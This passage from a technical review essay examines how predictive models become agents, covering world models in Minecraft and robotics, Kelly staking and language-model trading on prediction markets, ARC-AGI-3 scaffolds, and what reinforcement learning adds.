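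Dreamer 4 was the first agent to learn to obtain diamonds in Minecraft from recordings alone. The task takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions in a row. Dreamer 4 also clearly outperformed an earlier OpenAI agent that learned from recordings, using a hundredth of the data. Hafner and colleagues mention that training the whole network in the last phase, instead of freezing it, brings only small additional benefits and takes more computation. This is strong evidence that a policy can be learned separately from the rest of the network, though only after the network has learned about the tasks in the second phase.

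Hafner and colleagues also had to make the video predictor's forecasts depend on the agent's actions rather than on what players with the same task usually achieved. If the predictor received the task of finding a diamond as input, it might predict that a diamond will appear whatever the agent does, because players with that task usually found one. They therefore designed the network so that the policy receives the predictor's internal state, but the predictor doesn't receive the task. The task can then affect the predicted future only through the agent's actions. A penalty also keeps the policy close to what the recorded players did, which should keep it in situations that the model predicts well.

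Robotics has been moving towards closer integration. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *World Model for Robot Learning*, report a trend from separate video generators and controllers towards single networks that do both. Zhu explains why one network can be enough. If h is the history, a the next action and o the next observation, then

p(a, o | h) = p(a | h) · p(o | h, a) = p(o | h) · p(a | h, o)

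The factors in the first product are a policy and a world model, and those in the second are a forecaster and an inverse model, which infers the action that led from one observation to the next. A network that has learned the joint distribution can be used as any of these four, and it can learn the forecaster, p(o | h), from video with no recorded actions.

An agent that can predict an action and its result still needs a way to decide when to compare alternatives. *Train An Imaginative Agent* (2026) trains one network to propose actions and generate images of their results, then uses reinforcement learning to teach it to plan by choosing when to imagine further futures and which alternatives to consider.

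### Adding a world model to an existing policy

V-JEPA 2-AC and Octo differ in so many ways that their scores don't show how much prediction contributed. *World-in-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) came closer to measuring this by running the same policy with and without a world model. The policy proposes several plans, the world model generates the views each plan would lead to, and a scoring step picks the best plan. The agent acts on it, looks again, and repeats the process.

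The tests used four simulated tasks. In recognition, the agent moves around to identify an object that is partly hidden or seen from a bad angle. In navigation, it looks for the place where a photograph was taken. In the third task, it answers questions about a building after exploring it, and in the fourth, it controls a robot arm. The plans came from a crude hand-written rule, a vision-language model with 72 billion parameters, or, for the arm, a policy trained on demonstrations.

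| Task | Source of plans | Score alone | Score with the best world model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recognition | crude rule | 39.0% | 63.0% |
| Recognition | vision-language model | 50.3% | 64.8% |
| Navigation | crude rule | 2.1% | 22.9% |
| Navigation | vision-language model | 35.4% | 46.5% |
| Answering questions | vision-language model | 45.7 | 48.6 |
| Robot arm | trained policy | 24.0% | 44.7% |
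| Robot arm | vision-language model | 44.5% | 46.5% |

Navigation is a cleaner test of control than recognition, because in recognition the agent also used the generated views as evidence about what the object was. Part of the improvement in recognition therefore came from better perception.

In navigation, a world model made the crude rule succeed eleven times as often, but the vision-language model did even better without one. With the robot arm, the vision-language model alone did about as well as the weaker policy with a world model. A planner can choose only among the plans it receives, so a world model can't make up for a lack of good ones. When the plans were already good, adding a world model raised success by 11 percentage points in navigation but only 2 for the arm (4 trials out of 200). Zhang and colleagues suggest that contact between objects is much harder to predict than a change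 of viewpoint.

The table makes the world models look slightly better than they are, because each row shows only the best of as many as 17. However, in navigation, all 16 world models that Zhang and colleagues combined with the vision-language model did at least slightly better than no world model.

Whether a generated view matched what the agent would really see after the action mattered more than how attractive it looked, and the generators with the most attractive pictures were not the most useful. Wan2.1, a generator with 14 billion parameters, raised recognition to 58.3% off the shelf. SVD, with 1.5 billion, reached 61.0% after training on recordings of actions and the views that followed. As the number of these training examples grew from 400 to 80,000, recognition rose from 56.8% to 61.0% with SVD and from 60.3% to 63.3% with Wan2.1.

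Zhang and colleagues conclude that more action data helps more than a better generator, but one of their results counts against this as a general rule. The study's best recognition score, 64.8%, came from Runway Gen4, a commercial generator that takes commands as text and had no extra training on actions. They tested Gen4 only on recognition, so it may be less useful where the agent needs precise control over its movements.

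More search also raised recognition with SVD, from 53.4% with an average of 3 imagined futures per episode to 61.0% with 11.

### Few matched comparisons

In their September 2026 survey *Do World Models Make Better Robots?*, Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues argue that existing benchmarks can't establish whether prediction helps robots act. A proper test would run a direct policy and a matched agent that predicts and plans on the same tasks, and report the difference in success separately for each kind of ability. Of 160 benchmarks, they found 11 that explicitly compare the two approaches and 11 that partly do. Only 4 turn predictions into actions and score the outcome.

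Even the figure of 11 may be too high. The survey describes seven of these benchmarks in some detail, and five of those seven score predictions or answers without running an agent.

The complaint applies fully to the comparisons of V-JEPA 2-AC with Octo and of RoboJEPA with the π policies, where the systems differed in training data, networks and sometimes the form of the goal. It applies less to *World-in-World*, which holds the policy fixed and which Jena and colleagues count as a partial comparison. But in that benchmark, the agent with a world model also uses much more computation for each decision. An agent without one could use the same computation to generate and check more plans, and these results don't show how well it would do.

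A fair comparison should also give the agent without a world model other sources of the same knowledge. *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026) studies agents that operate a computer with the help of tutorials, and finds that a world model improves them little. One method it tests predicts three futures for each of three candidate actions and scores each future ten times, so it computes 90 scores to choose one action. A tutorial already describes what to do and often what will happen next, so this computation may add little.

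### What is cheap to add

In the frozen designs, adding a goal takes very little work. V-JEPA 2-AC and RoboJEPA need only a photograph to specify it. Strohm and colleagues left the world model as it was and trained a small network to convert a sentence, such as an instruction to push the purple object to the blue zone, into a goal that the planner could use. In tasks that required only moving the disc, the agent succeeded 84% of the time with a sentence and every time with a picture. Premise 4, that a goal can be attached from outside, is well supported for these designs.

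Adding an input for actions also takes fairly little data, at least to begin with. Sixty-two hours of robot data, less than 0.01% of the amount of video V-JEPA 2 learned from, was enough for a robot to reach any target it was shown. For reaching, navigating and getting a better view, engineers can build a useful agent from a good video predictor, a modest amount of action data and a generic search algorithm.

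Handling objects is harder, and it requires more than better prediction. When Strohm and colleagues gave their agent a picture of the final scene, it succeeded in 27% of medium pushing tasks and 16% of hard ones. With a picture for each stage of the push, it succeeded in 62% and 55%. The world model was the same in both cases, so it already contained enough knowledge for most of these pushes, but the planner had failed to find the intermediate steps from the final picture alone.

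## Evidence from forecasts turned into bets

A bettor has almost nothing to plan, whereas much of the difficulty in the robot tasks was finding the steps between the present scene and the goal. On prediction markets such as Kalshi and Polymarket, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 50 cents implies a probability of about 50%. A small bet on rain doesn't change the weather, and the bettor can find out whether it rained without betting, so there is no dual effect. Premise 1, that forecasts of observed data carry over to one's own actions, is almost automatically true here. Turning a forecaster into an agent should therefore require only a rule that converts a probability and a price into a stake.

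### The Kelly rule

The standard rule comes from a 1956 paper by John Kelly. Suppose a contract costs q, the bettor thinks it will pay with probability p, and the bettor spends a fraction f of their wealth on it. Their wealth changes by a factor of 1 + f(1 − q)/q if the event happens and 1 − f if it doesn't. Kelly chose f to maximize the expected logarithm of wealth, which determines how fast wealth grows over many bets:

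p · ln(1 + f(1 − q)/q) + (1 − p) · ln(1 − f)

Setting the derivative with respect to f to zero gives

f = (p − q)/(1 − q)

If p is below q, the bettor buys the opposite contract and uses 1 − p and 1 − q instead.

At a price of 0.50 and a forecast of 0.60, the rule stakes 20% of wealth. Wealth then typically grows by about 2% per bet if the forecast is right and shrinks by about 2% if the price is right. After 100 such bets, $1,000 typically becomes about $7,500 in the first case and $130 in the second.

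Kelly maximized the expected logarithm of wealth, which is linear in the probability p, so a bettor who is unsure of p needs only its mean. This is certainty equivalence, as in LQG. With the Kelly stake at price q, wealth is multiplied by p/q if the event happens and by (1 − p)/(1 − q) if it doesn't. A forecast's log score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, so the logarithm of wealth changes by the forecast's log score minus the price's. Without trading costs, a bettor can do no better than to forecast as well as possible and apply Kelly's formula.

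The same result shows why good calibration isn't enough. Suppose half of all contracts cost 70 cents, half cost 30 cents, and these prices match the true probabilities. A forecaster who always says 50% is perfectly calibrated, because half of the events happen. But a Kelly bettor who uses these forecasts typically loses about 8% of their wealth per bet.

### Forecasts no better than the price

Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) introduced Prophet Arena in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* to compare language models' forecasts with Kalshi's prices. They gave each model the same news and current prices for 1,367 events, then scored its probabilities by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 or 0). Lower is better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. They also calculated what each model would have earned by betting $1 in every market on whichever side looked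 better value.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Returned per $1 bet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 0.184 | $0.943 |
| Grok 4 | 0.189 | $0.864 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 | $0.909 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.197 | $0.883 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.219 | $0.805 |
| Market price | 0.187 | $0.899 |

GPT-5 matched the market's accuracy but still lost nearly 6 cents per dollar, partly because the betting rule requires a bet even when neither side offers a profit. A bettor who used the market's prices as forecasts lost about 10 cents per dollar, so GPT-5's forecasts may have reduced the loss, although the margins of error overlap.

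The Brier score and the return also weight errors differently. An error of two percentage points adds the same 0.0004 to the expected Brier score at any price. But buyers lose an average of 4 cents per dollar on a 50-cent contract with a true probability of 48%, and 40 cents per dollar on a 5-cent contract with a true probability of 3%.

Results from autumn 2026 are mixed on whether models have caught up with the market. In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026), the leading agents forecast about as well as the market. But in *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) found that the market did clearly better. They recorded search results for 150 open questions in September, then had four recent models forecast from those records. Their final forecasts had Brier scores between 0.217 and 0.244, against 0.176 for the market. GPT-6.1 Sol, released after the questions closed,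 scored 0.208.

The average of the four models' forecasts was as well calibrated as the market, but had only about half its resolution, which measures how well a forecaster separates events that will happen from events that won't. When Tao and colleagues simulated a $1 bet whenever a model disagreed with the price by more than 5 percentage points, every model lost 4 to 6 cents per dollar on bets held until the result, though these losses were too uncertain to rule out a profit. The models lost 11 to 14 cents per dollar if they instead sold at the next round of forecasts, and this loss was statistically significant for three of the four.

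Most of the gap in accuracy seems to come from missing information. The search results for one album included sales projections of at most 46,000 copies, while market prices implied a 99% chance of more than 50,000. The album sold 61,000, and no staking rule could have corrected a forecast based on those projections.

A forecast can also leave out something the bettor needs. Jang, Kim and Zhang (2025), in *The Losing Winner*, trained a small language model to label the next day's Bitcoin market as rising, flat or falling, with a reward for each correct label. The training made the labels more accurate but lowered the model's simulated trading return. According to a later paper, the most accurate version lost 14.8%. Jang and colleagues blame the reward, which ignored risk and the size of price changes. For example, a trader who gains 1% on each of nine days and loses 12% on the tenth is right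 90% of the time but ends about 4% down. The result is weak evidence against separating prediction from control, because a staking rule would need a probability distribution over returns, and the model produced only a label.

There is some evidence that forecasts can be turned into profitable bets. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a 14-billion-parameter model, trained on the outcomes of past questions, whose bets returned more than 10% in a simulation of Polymarket. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) found that ranking forecasters by profit gave the same order as ranking them by Brier score, both in the national presidential race and in the battleground states. The poll-based models were less accurate than the exchanges, and none would have made money by trading against Kalshi in any group of presidential contests.

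### Agents that trade with real money

In most of these tests, a fixed rule placed the bets. *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead gave six language models $10,000 each and let them trade on Kalshi for 57 days. The models could search the web, keep notes, and trade every 15 to 45 minutes. All six lost money, between 16.0% and 30.8% of their starting balance.

The same models lost only 1.1% on average on Polymarket, where they could search the whole exchange for markets instead of choosing from a fixed list. But that test covered just the last four weeks, and one model made no trades. The others made 18 to 155 trades each, compared with 129 to 886 on Kalshi over the full period, so the smaller losses may partly reflect less trading.

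Zhang and colleagues attribute the differences in the models' performance mainly to the accuracy of each model's first bet on a market. Between 71% and 97% of each model's settled Kalshi positions were about the weather, so the experiment mostly tested weather forecasting. The models made money on 15% to 52% of their settled positions, but these figures are hard to interpret without the prices, since someone who buys at 20 cents needs to win only one bet in five to break even. The model that lost the least made money on only 31% of its settled positions. Zhang and colleagues didn't compare the models' probabilities with the prices they paid, so it's unclear how much of the loss came from bad forecasts.

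Trading costs probably account for a substantial part. *PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026) gives Kalshi's fee for an immediate trade as 7% × price × (1 − price), or 1.75 cents on a 50-cent contract. Someone who buys at 50 cents and soon sells pays the fee twice. If buyers also pay 2 cents more than sellers receive, the total cost is 5.5 cents, or 11% of the stake. The models in Prediction Arena closed between 51% and 83% of their positions before the result was known.

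In Arora and Malpani's own test, an agent using GPT-4.1 nano, a small and now old model, lost $111, while an agent that traded at random lost $5. The GPT-4.1 nano agent lost more mainly because it bought 25 times as many contracts. It lost 5.3 cents per contract, slightly less than the random agent's 6.2 cents.

Prediction Arena also shows a problem with related bets that the simple Kelly formula doesn't address. One Grok model was up 15.5% in early February. On 11 February it lost 9% of its account in about five hours, when several related positions lost value at once. The rules limited each market to 15% of the account, but several bets on related events can amount to one large bet. To size them properly, an agent needs the probability of each combination of outcomes, which a list of separate forecasts doesn't contain.

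### Betting on one's own errors

A bettor looking for the best value tends to pick out the forecaster's mistakes, just as a planner searching an imperfect model tends to pick out the model's errors. Suppose every contract costs 50 cents and is worth exactly that, and the forecaster's errors have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Someone who buys only when the estimate is above 55% will expect an average profit of 11 cents per contract, but the actual average profit is zero.

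*JockeyBench* (2026), a test of betting on horse races, found this effect in language models. The models estimated each horse's chance of winning without seeing the odds, and a rule then selected bets on the horses that seemed underpriced. In one version of the test, seven of nine models on average underestimated horses' chances. But all nine overestimated the chances of the horses that the Kelly rule selected. Of 29 configurations, 25 had positive scores for forecasting, yet every one lost money on average, with either capped Kelly stakes or flat stakes. The racetrack's cut of the money bet also contributed to these losses.

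The 2026 World Cup was a test of what happens when agents make nearly the same forecasts but choose their own bets. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) had four models forecast all 104 matches and bet up to $100 of virtual money on each. The models agreed on the most likely result in 92% of matches. Their three-outcome Brier scores ranged from 0.471 to 0.483, compared with 0.469 for the market.

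| Model | Bets | Share against the market's favourite | Return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude | 73 | 58% | −18.1% |
| ChatGPT | 55 | 36% | +8.0% |
| Gemini | 103 | 14% | +3.7% |
| Grok | 104 | 5% | +10.3% |

Claude lost 24% on its bets against the favourite, and it tended to stake more when it was less confident. ChatGPT and Gemini also lost money on such bets. Grok made a profit, but it placed only five of them, which is too few to conclude much.

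The profits don't show that the other models bet skilfully. Favourites won more often than their prices implied, so betting $100 on the favourite in every match would have made 10%, about the same as Grok. A tournament with more upsets might have reversed the ranking.

In principle, the forecaster can remove the selection effect by treating the price as evidence. Tao and colleagues tried this by showing Gemini 3.8 Flash the market price, which cut its disagreement with the market by about half. Its Brier score improved by 0.018 but was still 0.010 worse than the market's, and it made no significant profit. A forecaster can therefore be separate from the staking rule, but it needs to know the price at which the agent will bet.

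### How much to stake

Many bettors stake only a fraction of what the Kelly rule recommends because they don't fully trust their forecasts. Staking a quarter of the Kelly amount is the same as applying the full rule to a weighted average of the original forecast (25%) and the market price (75%). The table shows typical growth per bet, before costs, for a bettor who believes a 50-cent contract has a 60% chance of paying.

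| True probability | Full Kelly (stake 20%) | Half Kelly (10%) | Quarter Kelly (5%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | +2.0% | +1.5% | +0.9% |
| 55% | 0.0% | +0.5% | +0.4% |
| 50% | −2.0% | −0.5% | −0.1% |

The middle row describes a forecaster who is about as accurate as the market but makes different errors, so the truth is on average about halfway between forecast and price. This forecaster makes nothing with full Kelly stakes, but with half the stake their wealth grows by 0.5% per bet, of which Kalshi's fee would take about 0.35 percentage points. So a forecaster can profit without being more accurate than the market, but only with information that the price lacks, and enough of it to cover the costs.

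Tao and colleagues' results suggest that their models had little such information. A blend with 20% weight on the models' average forecast and 80% on the price scored 0.179, slightly worse than the price alone. This blend corresponds to staking a fifth of the Kelly amount, so even cautious betting on these forecasts would probably not have been profitable.

Other agents had useful information and lost money by staking too much. Elm Wealth's *Do AIs Make Good Traders* (2026) describes a game in which four models traded stocks and bonds with borrowed money, starting with $1 million. Grok's returns averaged 4.46% a day with a standard deviation of 34.8%. Wealth compounds at roughly the average return minus half the variance, which for Grok was 4.5% − 6.1%, a loss of about 1.6% a day. If Grok had made the same bets at a third of the size, its wealth would typically have grown by about 0.8% a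 day. Instead, it finished with an average of $968,000. Claude made better bets on average and finished with $2.6 million, though Elm Wealth judged that all four models took far too much risk.

In *Beyond Forecasting*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the trading rule separately from the forecasts. They applied five rules to the forecasts and prices their agent had recorded while trading on Polymarket.

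| Which forecasts to bet on | Stake | Trades | Return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All that promise a profit | $10 each | 58 | −10.7% |
| All that promise a profit | proportional to the gap between forecast and price | 58 | −55.5% |
| Only gaps above 5 percentage points | $10 each | 48 | −9.3% |
| Those that pass risk checks | $10 each | 42 | −4.7% |
| Those that pass risk checks | quarter Kelly, with limits | 42 | +15.9% |

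The risk checks rejected trades with out-of-date prices, low confidence, too few willing buyers and sellers, or too much money already on the same event.

The range from −55.5% to +15.9% shows that the trading rule can matter a lot, but it is much weaker evidence that a good rule can make money from bad forecasts. The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.329, worse than always saying 50%. That score is partly a result of selection, because it covers only forecasts the agent wanted to bet on, but the ones that passed the risk checks still scored 0.258. The rules in the second and last rows both stake more when the gap between forecast and price is larger. One lost more than half the money and the other made a profit, so much of the difference depends on the 16 trades that the risk checks removed.

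The 42 remaining trades lost money at equal stakes, so the profit came from larger stakes on the trades that did well. With so few trades, that could easily be luck. Wang and colleagues calculated a 95% interval of +3.8% to +30.0%, but they treated the trades as independent. When they added 90 earlier trades, the combined 132 returned 5.9% at equal stakes, with an interval from −4.5% to +16.1%. They could not test the quarter-Kelly rule on the larger set because the earlier trades came from an account with about a hundred times as much money.

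One of the agent's recorded decisions shows why fractional stakes are sensible. In March 2026, the market gave a 34.6% chance that oil would not reach $100 a barrel by the end of the month. The agent estimated 82%, although it noted in its report that it had found little outside news. Full Kelly would have staked 72.5% of the account, and quarter Kelly 18.1%. If the market was right, full Kelly would typically lose 42% of the account on a bet like this, and quarter Kelly about 3%. If the agent was right, full Kelly would typically gain 61%, and quarter Kelly 23%.

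## Evidence from language models run as agents

A bettor can turn a forecast into an action with one line of arithmetic, but a language model run as an agent may take hundreds of actions before anyone can judge the result. It also has to select what information to gather, what to store and what to try.

### One turn of an agent

A language model only produces text. Everything else is the job of the scaffold, ordinary software around the model that feeds it observations, stores memory, calls tools and carries out its chosen actions. (Developers also call it a harness.) Suppose someone asks an agent why an online shop rejects some payments. One turn might go like this:

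| Step | What happens | Role | Done by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Observe | The latest error log enters the model's input | estimation | scaffold |
| Update memory | A note records that only foreign cards fail, and older logs shrink to a summary | estimation | model and scaffold |
| Propose | The model lists things to try, such as reading the currency settings or restarting the server | control | model |
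| Choose | The model weighs what each would probably do and picks one | control, based on predictions | model, sometimes a separate scoring step |
| Act | The command runs, and its output becomes the next observation | carrying out the choice | scaffold |

The notes and summaries serve as a belief state. An engineer could replace the filter in the reservoir's control loop without changing the controller. In most language-model agents, however, one network writes the notes, the proposals and the choice in a single stream of text, so the roles of filter and controller are much harder to separate.

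This loop goes back to ReAct (2022), a method by Shunyu Yao and colleagues for prompting a model to alternate between written reasoning and actions. AutoGPT, an open-source program from March 2023, ran GPT-4 in a similar loop with a stored memory and a goal the user typed in, and often got stuck repeating itself. Since then, developers have moved much of the loop into the models' training. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), its paper on a test of that name, the ARC Prize Foundation notes that chain-of-thought reasoning began as a technique outsiders wrapped around GPT-3 and later became part of OpenAI's o1 model. The foundation expects the best general ideas in scaffolds to be built into models too.

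An agent's ability can therefore come from the pretrained predictor, further training or the scaffold. How much each contributes changes whenever developers train a model to do something that a scaffold used to do.

### A test without instructions

In each ARC-AGI-3 game, the agent sees a 64×64 grid of coloured cells. It has up to five keys, an undo action and the ability to select a cell. Nobody tells it the rules or the goal, so it has to work out both by acting. Beyond the introductory levels, the designers required that random play solve a level at most once in 10,000 attempts. Adding a little noise to the agent's actions, which is enough exploration for many linear systems, is therefore not enough here.

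The score for a level is (human actions / agent's actions)², where the human figure comes from first-time players. If a person needs 10 actions, an agent scores 25% if it needs 20 and 1% if it needs 100. Actions taken to learn the rules count as much as actions taken to win, so probing is penalized, as in dual control.

In March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.5%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models. Claude Fable 5.2 led on the standard setup with 81.2%.

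The older ARC-AGI-2 makes a useful comparison. It shows a few worked examples of a rule that transforms one grid into another, then asks for the result on a new grid. The system has to infer the rule, but the evidence arrives without any action on its part. ARC Prize publishes both scores for many models:

| Model | ARC-AGI-2 (examples supplied) | ARC-AGI-3 (agent must explore) |
| --- | --- | --- |
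| GPT-6.1 Sol | 94.2% | 96.4% |
| GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 89.2% | 35.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 83.9% | 72.4% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October) | 78.1% | 5.8% |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small are almost equally good at inferring a rule from supplied examples, but one scores 28 times as high as the other when each has to collect the evidence itself. On its face, this is strong evidence that a good predictor can be a poor agent.

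Two problems weaken the comparison of ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 scores. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that frontier models have trained on many ARC-like puzzles, perhaps unintentionally, which would inflate their ARC-AGI-2 scores. One sign is that a Gemini model used the puzzles' colour code in its reasoning although the prompt never mentioned it. The results table also doesn't give the scaffold used for each ARC-AGI-3 score, and the choice of scaffold greatly affects the score.

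### The same model in different scaffolds

OpenAI's engineers were puzzled by GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, since the same model had solved open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to memory. The official setup discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. The setup also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. A frame has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the history could hold about 40 frames.

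OpenAI kept the reasoning and had old material summarised instead of dropped. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output. Later models show the same pattern:

| Model | Standard setup | Setup adapted to the provider |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (public games) | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra (maximum reasoning) | 62.7% | 98.6% |
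| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

For the OpenAI models, the adapted setup contains no hints about the games and no search procedure. Its higher score doesn't come from extra computation either. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the adapted run scored 98.6% and cost about $17,000, while the standard run scored 62.7% and cost about $26,000. The 36-point difference therefore reflects what the standard setup removes.

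A model that loses its reasoning has to redo it on every move and may not finish. If old frames are dropped, the model can't recover the lost observations by reasoning. In both cases, the agent on one move and the agent on the next have different information and share little besides the notes, much like the two operators in Witsenhausen's problem.

GPT-6 Astra's scores at different levels of reasoning fit this account. On the adapted setup, it scores between 96.7% and 99.9% whether it reasons at length or not at all. On the standard setup, its score rises from 17.5% with low reasoning to 62.7% with the maximum, as expected if the model has to work the game out afresh each time. Oddly, it scores 35.2% with reasoning switched off, twice its score with low reasoning. Perhaps it then does more of its thinking in the visible reply, which remains available on the next move.

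The Decoder reported that ARC Prize defended its setup by arguing that a fair comparison between models can't depend on each provider's own settings. ARC Prize now publishes both the standard and adapted figures. The standard setup makes sense for comparing companies' models, but the adapted figure is more informative about how much must be added to a predictor, because an agent without a usable memory fails for reasons that have little to do with choosing actions.

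Other scaffolds contribute strategy as well as memory, and they are harder to interpret. Before the launch, the foundation hired researchers to build general scaffolds using three of the public games, then tested the scaffolds on all the public games. With a scaffold from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, which shows that the model could read the grid and carry out a winning plan but lacked an approach. On another game it scored 0% with and without the scaffold, which shows that a hand-made approach can fail to transfer.

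Comparisons announced by scaffold builders also need careful reading. NVIDIA (2026) advertises that its AVO system raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%, but this compares ARC Prize's official score with a score on the easier public games.

### Agents that write their own world models

The scaffold that helped GPT-5.6 Sol most made it separate prediction from control explicitly. Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe this scaffold, called Schema, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. The model first decides which parts of the picture are objects. It then writes the game's rules as a program, tests the program against the record of everything that has happened so far, and corrects the program where they disagree. It plans by simulating actions in the program, then acts in the game. If the result differs from what the program predicted, the model revises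 the rules.

With Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.4% on the public games, compared with 38.3% when OpenAI improved only its memory. The higher score is somewhat inflated because Zeng and colleagues reran every game that scored below 80 with more reasoning and kept the better result, but these reruns are unlikely to explain most of the 57-point difference. Both setups used the same model weights, so most of what the agent needed must already have been in them, and the scaffold provided instructions for organising the work.

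Five weeks later, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the harder semi-private games with only its memory preserved. ARC Prize found that, without being told to, it was writing compact symbolic models of the games into its notes. These recorded where the objects were, how they interacted and which moves had to happen in what order. When ARC Prize gave it a place to run code, it wrote a small set of programs for each game. In a maze with guards, it started with a program for finding routes, then added others for handling combat and moving patrols, and for checking its predictions against what it saw.

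So when an agent whose training mixed prediction and control faced an unfamiliar system, it built a separate predictor and planner. This is good evidence that the division is useful, at least for systems whose rules fit in a short program. ARC-AGI-3 games are deterministic, so a program can match them exactly, and an exact program leaves no errors for a planner to exploit. Searching for a plan inside the program also takes little compute. ARC Prize observed that once a frontier model understands a game, it generally wins in about as many actions as a person. Modelling the games was therefore the bottleneck, and choosing actions was easy, as expected from premise 3.

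Hand-crafted structure can also hurt performance. A team called Tufa Labs won the first mid-year prize for open-source systems with a small open model that played by writing and running Python. According to ARC Prize, the team credited better base models for much of its success and found that hand-crafted tools made results worse. Tufa Labs later won the year's ARC-AGI-3 competition with a score of 72.6%.

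Outside such games, the agent usually can't write down the rules, so some designers give it a learned forecaster of text instead. Qwen-AgentWorld, released in June 2026, predicts what a computer terminal would show after a given command, so that an agent can check the command before running it. *False Prophets* (Imgrund, Wimbauer et al., 2026) shows how this goes wrong. In its opening example, a script is supposed to delete old files from a project folder, which it finds through a setting that exists on GitHub's servers. The forecaster predicts a harmless clean-up, as if the setting also existed on the agent's machine. On the real machine the setting is empty, and the command deletes system programs.

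Some of these errors will remain no matter how good the forecaster gets. The result of a command may depend on which of two processes finishes first, or on a software update released after the model was trained. No program can predict in general how long another program will run. Imgrund and colleagues found that an attacker trying to cause wrong predictions can succeed up to 95% of the time for some kinds of command. An honest agent would encounter such cases far less often, though a planner that searches many commands can encounter them without an attacker.

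### What further training adds

Further training might give a model abilities that its pretrained predictor lacks, or it might only bring out abilities already there. In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They compared reasoning models with their base models on problems in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The reasoning models solved more problems when given one try per problem, but the base models solved more at least once when given dozens or hundreds of tries per problem.

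In such a test, a base model that solves a problem 2% of the time has a 99.4% chance of solving it at least once in 256 tries. By this measure, training mostly made the models reliable at things they could already do occasionally. Constantin Venhoff and colleagues reached a similar view in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025). Without changing a base model's weights, they adjusted its internal activity at about one word in eight to trigger a kind of reasoning step when a reasoning model would have taken it. This closed up to about nine-tenths of the performance gap between the two models.

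*ProRL* (2025) provides evidence on the other side. Mingjie Liu and colleagues trained a model with reinforcement learning for much longer than usual and on a wider range of tasks, and it then solved some problems that its base model never solved, however many tries it had. The gains were largest where the base model had been weakest. So the earlier result may be partly due to short training runs. Frontier developers now train for far longer than academic groups could in 2025.

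This disagreement matters less for agents than it might seem, because training can make the difference between a useful agent and a useless one even if all its knowledge comes from the predictor. On a task with 20 steps that must all be correct, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes 12% of the time, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 82% of the time. A test that allows 256 tries would show no difference between them, since both would almost certainly succeed at least once, but an agent operating a company's payment system gets only one try.

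The most striking evidence that agent training can require few examples comes from *LIMI* (2025), which reports training on just 78 demonstrations of software development and scientific research. The resulting model scored 73.5% on AgencyBench, a set of long agent tasks, while GLM-4.5, the model it started from, scored 45.1%. Its score was also about 1.5 times that of models trained on 10,000 examples.

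*LIMI* supports the claim that the last stage of turning a forecaster into an agent can require very few demonstrations when the earlier stages went well. Its broader conclusion, that agency comes from carefully chosen demonstrations and not from large amounts of data, goes too far. GLM-4.5's developers had already trained it extensively to use tools and write code, so the 78 demonstrations refined an existing agent. Each demonstration also recorded a whole task, which holds far more than a single question and answer. AgencyBench comes from the same group, so it would help to see the result on tests that others designed.

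Small models have more to gain from reinforcement learning. When Schmied and colleagues used it to train the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on tic-tac-toe, the model's average result against a random opponent rose from 0.15 to 0.75, where 1 means winning every game. Against a near-perfect opponent, it went from losing almost every game to drawing. But to play well it needed a list of the legal moves, which is the kind of information a scaffold supplies.

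### Exploration, then and now

According to Schmied and colleagues, two groups found in 2024 that language models did not explore reliably in bandit problems. To find out why, Schmied and colleagues gave Gemma 2 models ten buttons with noisy rewards and 50 presses. With written reasoning, the two larger models tried six or seven buttons on average and the smallest tried four. Without it, all three tried only two or three. After about ten presses, the models mostly settled on the best button they had found so far.

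The models had the relevant knowledge. Schmied and colleagues asked the largest model to calculate upper confidence bound (UCB) values and then act on them. UCB is a standard method that adds a bonus to each button's average reward, with larger bonuses for buttons the agent has pressed less often. The model identified the right button 87% of the time. Yet even after a correct calculation, it pressed the best button among those it had already tried more often (58%) than the one it had just calculated to be best (21%). By the paper's definitions, these two can differ only when the agent has never pressed the recommended button, so the model was choosing a familiar button after calculating that it should try a new one.

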